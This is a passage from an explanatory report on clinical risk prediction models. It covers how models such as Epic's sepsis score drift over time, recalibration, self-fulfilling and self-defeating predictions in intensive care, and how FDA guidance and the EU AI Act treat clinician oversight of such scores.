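| Neural network, Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
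| Neural network, vital signs and age | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

The AUC of the neural network with Epic's inputs fell to 0.525 in the last period, which is almost chance. In October 2015, the hospital had switched from the ICD-9 system of diagnosis codes to its successor, ICD-10. The network had learned only the old codes, so it could no longer detect conditions such as diabetes or heart failure in the new records. When the researchers retrained the network without the codes, its AUC in the last period was 0.671.

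Yang and colleagues conclude that the new codes were a major cause of the decline. That holds for the neural network but not for logistic regression, which lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. Something else must have made logistic regression worse, and there are several possible causes. Over the decade, doctors took fewer samples to test for infection, especially in the first ten hours. Screening for MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. Clinicians also told the researchers that the hospital had acquired or partnered with other hospitals, which may have changed both its patients and its practices.

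The fall in testing also changed the recorded start of sepsis, which under Sepsis-3 depends partly on when a doctor orders a culture. The average start moved from 9 hours after admission to 12, although patients may have been falling ill just as early. A model can therefore look less accurate because doctors have changed how they test for the illness it predicts.

These figures come from replicas at one hospital, so they don't show how fast the commercial models declined, and a hospital could also have retrained those models along the way. But the figures show a weakness in the common practice of mixing patients from all years and testing on a random share of them. The neural network with Epic's inputs scored 0.787 in such a test. Part of that higher score comes from having more patients to train on, but a developer who saw only this figure would have had no warning of the decline.

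The study tracked how well the models ranked patients, but not whether their calibration drifted. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of heart surgery scores, notes that American surgeons periodically re-estimate their standard models to correct such drift. It adds that studies of machine-learned models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

The pandemic was a much more sudden change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because of frequent false alerts associated with COVID-19, according to *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023). The paper also describes a study of 24 hospitals in which sepsis alerts became more frequent as the share of patients with COVID-19 rose. Fever was often a sign of bacterial sepsis in the patients used to train the model, but it usually had another explanation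 in patients with COVID-19.

Calling these alerts false could be misleading, because many of the patients were dangerously ill. A patient may have needed attention for a different reason than the one the alert indicated.

### What recalibration and retraining restore

The simplest fix is to adjust *a*, which raises or lowers all the predictions together. Adjusting *b* as well corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. Neither adjustment changes how patients are ranked, so neither can improve the AUC. Improving it requires changing the weights of individual inputs, adding new inputs or training a new model.

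The nausea model needed more than a simple adjustment. *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* describes how researchers in Utrecht updated it after anaesthetists had adopted newer inhaled drugs and used less nitrous oxide, a gas that can cause nausea. The original formula gave inhaled anaesthesia a weight of 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of nausea. The researchers multiplied all the old weights by 0.79, because the predictions were too extreme. They then subtracted another 0.22 from the weight for inhaled anaesthesia, leaving 0.35, which raises the odds by about 40%. They also added an input for day-surgery patients, who have less nausea.

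Kappen and colleagues compared the original and updated models on the same later patients. The update raised the calibration slope from 0.57 to 1.00 and the AUC from 0.62 to 0.68, so it corrected the calibration almost completely but only slightly improved how well the model ranked patients by risk. The updated model still did not reduce nausea when anaesthetists saw only the predicted percentage.

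It is less clear how much local training has helped Epic's sepsis model. The company changed the algorithm, inputs and definition of sepsis at the same time, and every hospital in the study by Wong and colleagues had trained the model locally. The version at Tufts was not trained locally and had an AUC of 0.86 per patient, in the middle of the range Wong and colleagues found. This suggests much of the improvement came from the new design, although the hospitals and methods differ too much for a firm comparison.

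A locally trained model can also lose accuracy over time. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on patients from early 2023 and found no decline between March and August 2024. That is encouraging, but the replicas in Boston also held steady for the first few years. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) argues that hospitals should validate a model repeatedly, because both a new location and the pandemic had affected Epic's first model.

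An automatic update can even make predictions worse. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against reflexive recalibration* that hospitals should first find out why the predictions are wrong. If the diagnosis codes have changed, the right repair is to translate the new codes, because raising or lowering everyone's risk would still leave the score treating patients with diabetes as if they did not have it. If doctors are ordering fewer cultures, recorded sepsis may fall while real sepsis does not, and a hospital that recalibrated to its records would then underestimate the risk.

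### Why clinicians rarely notice

Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients in a year whose predicted risk is 20% but whose real risk is 12%. On average, three of them will have the outcome instead of five. But even if the score were right, three or fewer would have the outcome in about 23% of years by chance. So even a doctor who kept perfect notes would have little reason to suspect the score, and few doctors keep such notes.

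Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it to draw a precise calibration curve. In the study by Wong and colleagues, about 3.3% of encounters involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital would need roughly 6,000 encounters to reach 200 cases. A clinician with 500 encounters a year would need 12 years, during which the patients, treatments and probably the model would change. Small hospitals have the same difficulty and may have to pool their data with others.

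Clinicians can't detect some errors in a score from the patients they treat, however many they see. A nurse who has worked only at Michigan can't tell that a cutoff of 14 there identifies the same share of septic patients as a cutoff of 37 at Emory. A doctor deciding whether one Black patient needs extra help doesn't see that White patients with the same score are less ill. When the hospital records the wrong outcome, even a doctor who looks up every patient's outcome will find records that match the score.

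Information about a score's accuracy often goes to people other than the clinicians who use it. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic said its customers have complete transparency because administrators can see the full formula and the company's accuracy figures on its customer website. But administrators don't decide whether to believe an alert, and a Michigan nurse could not have learned from the company's figures that the AUC there was 0.63.

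Clinicians notice when alerts become much more frequent, as they did during the pandemic. They are less likely to notice if a model begins to give septic patients lower scores, because they would receive fewer alerts and might well think the model had improved.

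## How acting on a prediction changes whether it comes true

A score can also become wrong, or appear to be right, because clinicians act on it. A prediction that a patient will probably die may change the treatment, and with it the patient's chances. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it leads to decisions that make the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it leads to decisions that prevent that outcome.

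### Treatment withheld and shock prevented

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both effects with imagined examples. In the example of a self-fulfilling prediction, a hospital decides not to offer ECMO, which supports the heart and lungs by using a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. It sets this limit because ECMO is scarce and has serious complications. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies.

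Other transplant patients die in the same way. When the hospital retrains the model on the records from 2020 to 2025, those records include no transplant patients who survived, so the model predicts a survival chance of 0%. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't find out, because none of them receives it. The individual deaths would not look suspicious either, because about 91 in every 100 of the earlier patients would have died even if they had all received ECMO.

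A prediction can defeat itself when doctors act on it. For example, a model warns that a ward patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, and doctors prevent this by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. Suppose the model gives 100 such patients a 60% risk and early treatment prevents 40 of the 60 expected cases. Anyone who later compares the predictions with the records will find 20 cases and conclude that the model overestimates risk threefold, and this apparent error would be even larger if treatment had prevented more cases.

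### How a harmful model can keep a good AUC

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a hospital would fail to notice the harm. They call the use of a model harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the earlier treatment policy. They call it self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it. This differs from the usual meaning of the word, because it refers to how well the model ranks patients, and a model can be self-fulfilling in this sense while helping them.

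The setting is deliberately simple. Patients either receive a treatment or do not, the outcome either happens or does not, and the model bases its prediction on a single yes-or-no fact about the patient. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The threshold lies between the predictions for patients with and without that fact, so treatment changes for only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same.

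In one example, a cancer centre wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of palliative radiotherapy. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each kind.

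| | All patients treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Deaths | 80 | 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUC improves. An earlier version of the paper, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), shows that with one yes-or-no fact the AUC is simply the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones:

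before: (70/120 + 50/80) / 2 = 0.60

after: (70/100 + 70/100) / 2 = 0.70

The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the doctors' decision has widened the gap between the two groups.

If treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, as when a hospital predicts survival and reserves an effective treatment for patients with a good outlook, the AUC cannot fall. If treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, as when doctors give an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, the AUC must fall. Whether patients gained or lost also depends on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one.

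| What the model predicts, and who is now treated | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival; patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

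The last row is closest to how hospitals use most warning scores, and in that case a falling AUC is a good sign. Suppose 50 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. The AUC is 0.66. A drug for the high-risk group then prevents 20 of the 50 heart attacks, and the AUC drops to 0.57. If a hospital switched the model off because of the drop, it would no longer prevent those 20 heart attacks.

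These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy before launch, so an excellent validation study does not protect against harm. The harm does not require unusual treatments either. van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects, and found harmful models whose AUC stayed the same or rose even when the treatment effect was moderate and similar in both groups. In some simulations, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

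Successful treatment has been suggested as a partial explanation for the low AUC of Epic's original sepsis model at Michigan, but this could be true only to the extent that clinicians saw the scores and acted on them. The recorded diagnosis of sepsis also depends partly on what clinicians order. An alert that prompts a culture and antibiotics can lead to a doubtful case being recorded as sepsis, so the prediction may come true in the records even when treatment is helping the patient.

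### Calibration gives the harm away, until someone retrains the model

In the cancer example, a calibration check after launch would have detected the harm. The model was calibrated before launch, when it gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival. Once doctors stopped treating these patients, 30% survived, so the prediction was 20 percentage points too high.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this has to happen. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors begin to use it, then for each group of patients either the treatment did not change or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. The proof rests on a simple product:

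change in a group's outcome rate = change in the share treated × effect of the treatment

The patients with fast-growing tumours all stop receiving a treatment that raises survival by 20 percentage points, so their survival falls by 20 points. The model can stay calibrated only if the share of patients treated doesn't change or the treatment has no effect on survival. A hospital that insists on unchanged calibration after launch is therefore requiring a model that has no effect on the outcome it predicts.

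The usual response to poor calibration is to update the model. Retrained on the new records, it would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 30% chance of survival, which matches what the hospital observes. The retrained model is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.70, so it looks better than the original on every standard measure. This is consistent with the theorem because the relaunch changes nothing, since doctors had already stopped treating these patients. The harm would show only in a comparison with the period before the first launch, when 120 of 200 patients survived, compared with 100 afterwards. A doctor who reads 30% where the screen used to show 50% also has less reason to offer the treatment.

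The theorem holds for a model whose only input is one yes-or-no fact, but not for every model with more inputs. With many inputs, different kinds of patients can share the same predicted risk. Suppose 200 patients have a predicted risk of 20%, and a new treatment lowers the risk to 10% for half of them and raises it to 30% for the other half. On average, 20% still have the outcome, so the model remains calibrated even though the treatment substantially changed every patient's risk.

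The assumption of a uniform earlier policy is just as restrictive. The anaesthetists in Utrecht already gave more anti-nausea drugs to higher-risk patients before they saw a score. In such a hospital, a model can change the treatment of both groups, and a rise or fall in the AUC no longer shows whether patients benefited. A change in the mix of patients or another outside cause of drift can also move the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to later work and recommend their table only for retrospectively judging models that hospitals introduced without a proper trial.

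These limits weaken the table much more than they weaken the warning that a good AUC does not prove a model is safe. One realistic counterexample is enough to support that warning, and the simple setting provides one.

### Withdrawal of life support

Doctors have worried about self-fulfilling predictions in intensive care since long before machine learning. *Burying our mistakes* reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Several studies it cites link such decisions to a doctor's belief that the patient is unlikely to survive, for example that the chance of survival is below 10%, the cut-off in the ECMO example. In *Outcome in Patients with Isolated Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, doctors had withdrawn treatment from 45 of the 55 patients who died in hospital.

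Once doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment because they predict a poor outcome, nobody can check the prediction. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* describes 69 cardiac arrest patients whose doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological outlook. All but one died in hospital. They would have died whether the predictions were right or wrong, so their deaths are not evidence that the predictions were accurate. Exceptions occasionally arise by chance. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation. These cases prove that such predictions can be wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

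Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often patients who died might otherwise have recovered. They studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died, but it was uncertain whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological outlook. The other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, sometimes perhaps after doctors had decided against further treatment.

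Thirty-eight specialists from several countries reviewed these 1,431 cases in groups of three or four. Each estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery (Elmer and colleagues) | At least one specialist | Every specialist who reviewed the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 (16%) |
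| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

The 64% is the share of patients for whom the most optimistic specialist saw at least a 1% chance of recovery. The median estimate was below 1%. The reviewers unanimously put the chance at 10% or more for only 18 patients. On these figures, most of the patients would have died or remained unconscious anyway, and a minority might have recovered.

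The specialists may also have been too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawal of life support is common, so their experience contains the same bias. Specialists from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and the reviewers gave all of them a good chance of recovery, but this shows only that they recognise clear recoveries.

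The timing of withdrawals is also concerning. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook happened within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. Some families may have chosen withdrawal for other reasons, such as the quality of life they expected for the patient. Elmer and colleagues do not judge whether individual decisions were right.

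A German study is more reassuring. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. The researchers checked four signs of severe brain damage: absent eye reflexes, a highly abnormal recording of brain activity, no brain response to nerve stimulation, and a high blood level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release. Sixteen patients had at least two of these signs at their last tests within 14 days, and none of them had a good outcome.

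With only sixteen patients, this result is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 20%. But Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy, in settings where withdrawal was rare or did not happen, that also found no good outcomes among patients with two bad signs. Doctors there may still treat patients less intensively if they expect them to die, which would make the signs look more reliable than they are.

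The German results also show how much waiting helps. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well had absent eye reflexes. One patient who recovered had two bad signs in the first week but none by the second. The signs also miss many patients, since most of those with poor outcomes had fewer than two.

The two studies are compatible. Several bad signs that persist into the second week seem to predict a poor outcome for biological reasons, whatever doctors do. The danger that a prediction will make itself come true is greatest when doctors act within the first few days or on a single finding. The German researchers also compared their patients with 39 others whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early. The condition of these 39 was similar to or worse than that of the patients who did badly under continued care, and unlike that of the patients who recovered. Early withdrawal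 in these hospitals therefore probably deprived few patients of a good recovery, though American practice may differ.

Most of this evidence concerns doctors reading tests, not software that shows a score. The mechanism is the same for both, and a model trained on hospital records would reproduce the problem, because every death after life support is withdrawn would count as a correct prediction of death. Clinical trials have begun to guard against this. Under the protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, a doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received makes the prognosis at least 72 hours after the patient enters the trial, and gives no advice on withdrawing life support.

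### Retraining and successive models

Retraining a model after a self-defeating prediction can remove the protection it gave patients. In the septic shock example, the records after launch show 20 cases among 100 patients whose original risk was 60%. A model retrained on these records predicts a 20% risk for such patients. If doctors treat early only when the predicted risk is above 30%, they stop treating these patients early, and the number who develop shock returns to 60 in 100. The next retraining raises the predicted risk again, and the cycle can repeat.

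A 2023 simulation estimated the size of such effects using about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes the simulation's three scenarios, and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results.

| Simulated scenario | Effect on accuracy |
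|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model for kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each loses 1% to 28% of its effective accuracy |

In the second scenario, which is the least obvious, preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records no longer show how dangerous the early signs of kidney injury are when nobody acts on them. A team that builds a mortality model years later may not know that another model's predictions affected its data. The researchers therefore recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction has influenced.

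These percentages depend on how often the simulated doctors followed the models and how well their treatments worked. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) varied both in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Among patients a published model had flagged, they assigned treatment to some who had not received it and cancelled a share of the bad outcomes. The model's AUC fell steadily as treatment became more common and more effective, although its predictions had not changed. In a second simulation, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points distorted the observed positive predictive value by about 65%.

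One proposed correction to the positive predictive value counts the cases that treatment prevented. Suppose software sends alerts for 200 patients and 40 of them have the outcome, giving an apparent positive predictive value of 20%. If treatment prompted by the alerts prevented another 20 cases, then 60 of the 200 would have had the outcome without treatment, and the corrected value is 30%. Calculating the number of prevented cases requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can confirm that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient, but hospitals don't use most deterioration scores this way.

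The mathematics of performative prediction describes where repeated retraining leads. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review this work. Its central quantity is the performative risk, the average error of a model on the data that arise after people start using it:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ for its error on one case z, and D(θ) for the population of cases that results from using the model with those settings. Ordinary training treats that population as fixed. Researchers have studied when repeated use and retraining converge on a model that fits the data it helps to create.

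When predictions affect outcomes, a model can be accurate and stable under retraining but still be disastrous for patients. In the ECMO example, the retrained model predicts 0% survival for transplant patients, and none of them survives. Its error for this group is zero, and more retraining will not change its prediction. A developer who aimed only to minimise performative risk would have no reason to object, because performative risk measures accuracy and not benefit to patients.

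### How large the effect is in real hospitals

Randomized trials of scores measure the effect directly. In the Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial, 4.3% of patients died under usual care, compared with 3.6% of those whose doctors received warnings. A model that correctly predicted the death rate under usual care would therefore have appeared to overestimate deaths in the warning group by about a fifth. In the CONCERN trial, the risk of death was about 36% lower in units with the score, so such a model would have appeared to overestimate deaths there by more than half. In the first Utrecht trial, the score hardly changed the rate of nausea, so using it barely affected its accuracy.

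A prediction's influence on the outcome depends on how much the score changes treatment and how much that treatment changes the outcome. When clinicians ignore the score, as doctors at the Swiss rehabilitation clinic mostly did, or when the treatment does little, the prediction has almost no influence. Most of these trials tested warnings meant to prompt more care, so they provide much more evidence about self-defeating predictions than about self-fulfilling ones.

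Small effects are very hard to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many cases researchers need if they assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes. With *s* for the sum of the two outcome rates and *d* for the difference between them, the minimum number in each group is:

*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

For survival rates of 50% and 30%, as in the cancer example, *N* is about 46. For death rates of 10% and 9%, it is about 6,600, and even then a test would detect the difference only about half the time. The formula also assumes that the prediction affects all patients alike. If it helped some and harmed others, the effects could cancel out. Random predictions would also mean giving doctors made-up forecasts about real patients, which no hospital could justify for a decision about life support. Randomly choosing which doctors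 see the real score is easier to defend.

Such trials can take years, and the hospital may have changed the model by the end. An easier option is to compare patients just above and just below the threshold, as in the study of the Epic Deterioration Index, but retraining disrupts this comparison because it changes both the model and the threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes also calculating each patient's risk under the earlier versions of the model and comparing patients whose predicted risks are similar under every version.

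### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

An ordinary model estimates what will happen to a patient if doctors go on treating such patients as they did in the past. A doctor who is choosing a treatment needs to know what will happen with it and without it. Models that answer this question make what statisticians call predictions under intervention. For the cancer centre, such a model would give two figures for each patient. In the original example radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so they would be:

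| Chance of surviving six months | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50% | 30% |

The doctors would now treat the patients with fast-growing tumours and spare the others the side effects. Of the 200 patients, 120 would survive, as many as when everyone was treated. The predictions would also stay correct after the policy changed, because each one is made for a specified treatment.

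The same distinction matters for ECMO, because patients with the same predicted risk of death may not benefit equally. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a high risk may mean ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, while a patient with the same risk after a stem-cell transplant might benefit.

The cancer centre could not have produced the right-hand column from its own records, because it had treated everyone. It would have needed a large randomized trial with detailed data on each patient, or records of similar patients not given radiotherapy. Using such records would reintroduce confounding, because doctors have reasons for treating some patients and not others.

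In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) addressed these problems for heart disease and stroke, using the records of 4 million British patients. Ordinary models often make blood pressure drugs look harmful because the people who take them were already at higher risk. One remedy is to take the drug's effect from trials and hold it fixed in the model.

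Subtracting a drug's benefit from a patient's predicted risk works at the first visit but can fail at the next. Suppose a patient has a ten-year risk of 20%, and a drug that lowers blood pressure from 140 to 130 cuts the risk by a fifth, to 16%. At the next visit, the model subtracts the drug's benefit again and also predicts a lower risk because the patient's blood pressure has fallen, even though the drug works by lowering blood pressure. If the lower reading reduces the prediction by another fifth, the predicted risk falls to 12.8%, although the drug has only had the effect that the first forecast already included. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this double counting by continuing to use the blood pressure from before treatment.

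Records rarely include diet, exercise and similar measures, so the researchers model each one through its effect on risk factors such as blood pressure. This assumes that two measures with the same effect on blood pressure reduce heart disease equally through that effect, and that the researchers know which factors influence which. Fixing the effects in advance also made the predictions less accurate. Using an ordinary model for the first visit and a causal model for later changes reduced the average calibration error from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points, but this version depends on measurements from whichever visit happened to come first.

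Heart disease prevention is an unusually favourable case because researchers have tested the main drugs in many large trials. Intensive care has far fewer such trials, and researchers cannot ethically withdraw life support from patients at random. A hospital that acts on a simple risk score also stops collecting some of the data it would need to build a better model. Once doctors stop offering ECMO to transplant patients, the hospital's new records include no transplant patients who received it, so evidence has to come from older records, other hospitals or a new trial.

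## What the law assumes about the clinician's final say

American and European law is often more lenient towards a score if a human makes the final decision. In the United States, software can avoid regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. In the European Union, people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions made without meaningful human involvement. US Medicare lets private insurers use an algorithm to forecast how much care a patient needs, but they can't end care based on the forecast alone. These rules all assume that the human uses independent judgement, but clinicians do so only on some wards.

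### When decision support is not a medical device

The US Congress created the exemption for decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, interprets it. Software for health professionals is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
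2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood pressure reading.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about it.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of the four is legally a device, and its maker may need the agency's authorization to sell it.

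The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, makers state which patients the software is for and what data it uses. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the test patients resemble their own. The output should identify missing or unexpected patient data. In one of the FDA's examples, developers trained a program on 100,000 cases from 10 sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The program is a device because it does not give the doctor enough information about its inputs, the independence of the test data or the variables that most influenced the recommendation.

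For a machine-learned score, then, independent review mostly means reading about the model. Even a good description doesn't let a doctor tell whether the model's 30% is right for a particular patient. The description may also be fairly general. In their commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) conclude that the FDA now expects less detailed disclosure than it did in 2022. The agency wants makers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader, which is sensible, since few clinicians would read a long technical document during a shift.

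The fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends and discloses. The maker does not have to show that clinicians review anything, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can do so. In the JAMA experiment with biased models, clinicians who saw an explanation did little better than those who did not, so giving clinicians material to review does not mean they will catch an error.

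A maker may also sell a score as advice for doctors to consider, and a hospital may then write it into a binding protocol. The exemption does little to prevent this, because the FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine largely to others.

### Risk scores and time-critical alerts

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated any risk score for a specific condition as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, which failed the third criterion. The agency deleted that statement when it revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and that otherwise meets the criteria. Its examples include several risk scores. This policy is enforcement discretion rather than an exemption, and the FDA can withdraw it later, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out.

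| Software (examples from the FDA's guidance) | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Regulated device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning before surgery | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
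| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Regulated device |
| Detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis from the record and alerts staff | Regulated device |
| Analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and alerts staff to deterioration | Regulated device |

The agency bases the distinction on urgency because of automation bias. It reasons that a clinician who must act immediately probably lacks time to review the basis of a recommendation, and so is more likely to rely on it. The pathology experiment with a countdown supports this only weakly.

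Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not define "time-critical". The University of Pennsylvania's prediction of death within 180 days resembles the examples the guidance treats leniently, while an index that a hospital recalculates every 15 minutes and sends straight to a response team resembles those it regulates. Vanderbilt's prediction of a suicide attempt within 30 days is harder to place, because a doctor who takes the warning seriously has to respond during the visit even though the prediction covers a month.

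A sepsis alert on a ward may not have been through FDA review, even though the agency considers such software a device. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, but the FDA did not authorize its first AI tool for sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, until April 2024. The FDA's guidance is also not legally binding. It describes how the agency reads the statute, and a maker may argue for another reading.

Models that hospitals build for their own patients fit this system poorly. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb thinks the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

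The FDA may eventually rely less on a single line between advice and devices. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI that would rate software by how serious an error's consequences are and how independently the software acts. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists the paper's four levels of independence: non-directive output, output that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and full autonomy. The first two correspond roughly to assistive and directive displays. But the discussion paper proposes no change in policy, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) stresses, and the proposal does not cover older kinds of risk score.

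### Article 14 and the delay in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies many medical AI systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something these people must be able to remain aware of, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

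Awareness is a weak defence against bad advice, since the Pakistani physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on language models still did much worse when the advice they received contained errors. Article 26 places a more demanding duty on hospitals, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If nurses need a doctor's permission to depart from an alert, the hospital would struggle to argue that they have the authority to oversee the system. It could name the doctor as the overseer instead, but the doctor would then need enough time and information to do the job.

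None of these high-risk duties applies yet in December 2026. They were due to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for systems embedded in regulated products, but the EU postponed both dates. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. One reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they would follow to comply.

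Most hospital scores probably belong to the later group. *EU AI Omnibus*, an account of the political agreement that preceded the law, includes medical devices in that group. European device law generally counts software as a device if doctors use its output to decide on diagnosis or treatment, and requires an outside body to assess it. That requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. The Act also lists emergency triage separately as a high-risk use, so the earlier date could apply to a triage score. If a hospital builds software for its own use, device law may not require an outside assessment, and it is then less clear whether the software is high-risk.

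Even before those dates, European hospitals have legal duties under device law and data protection law. A data protection ruling bears directly on what it means for a human to decide.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

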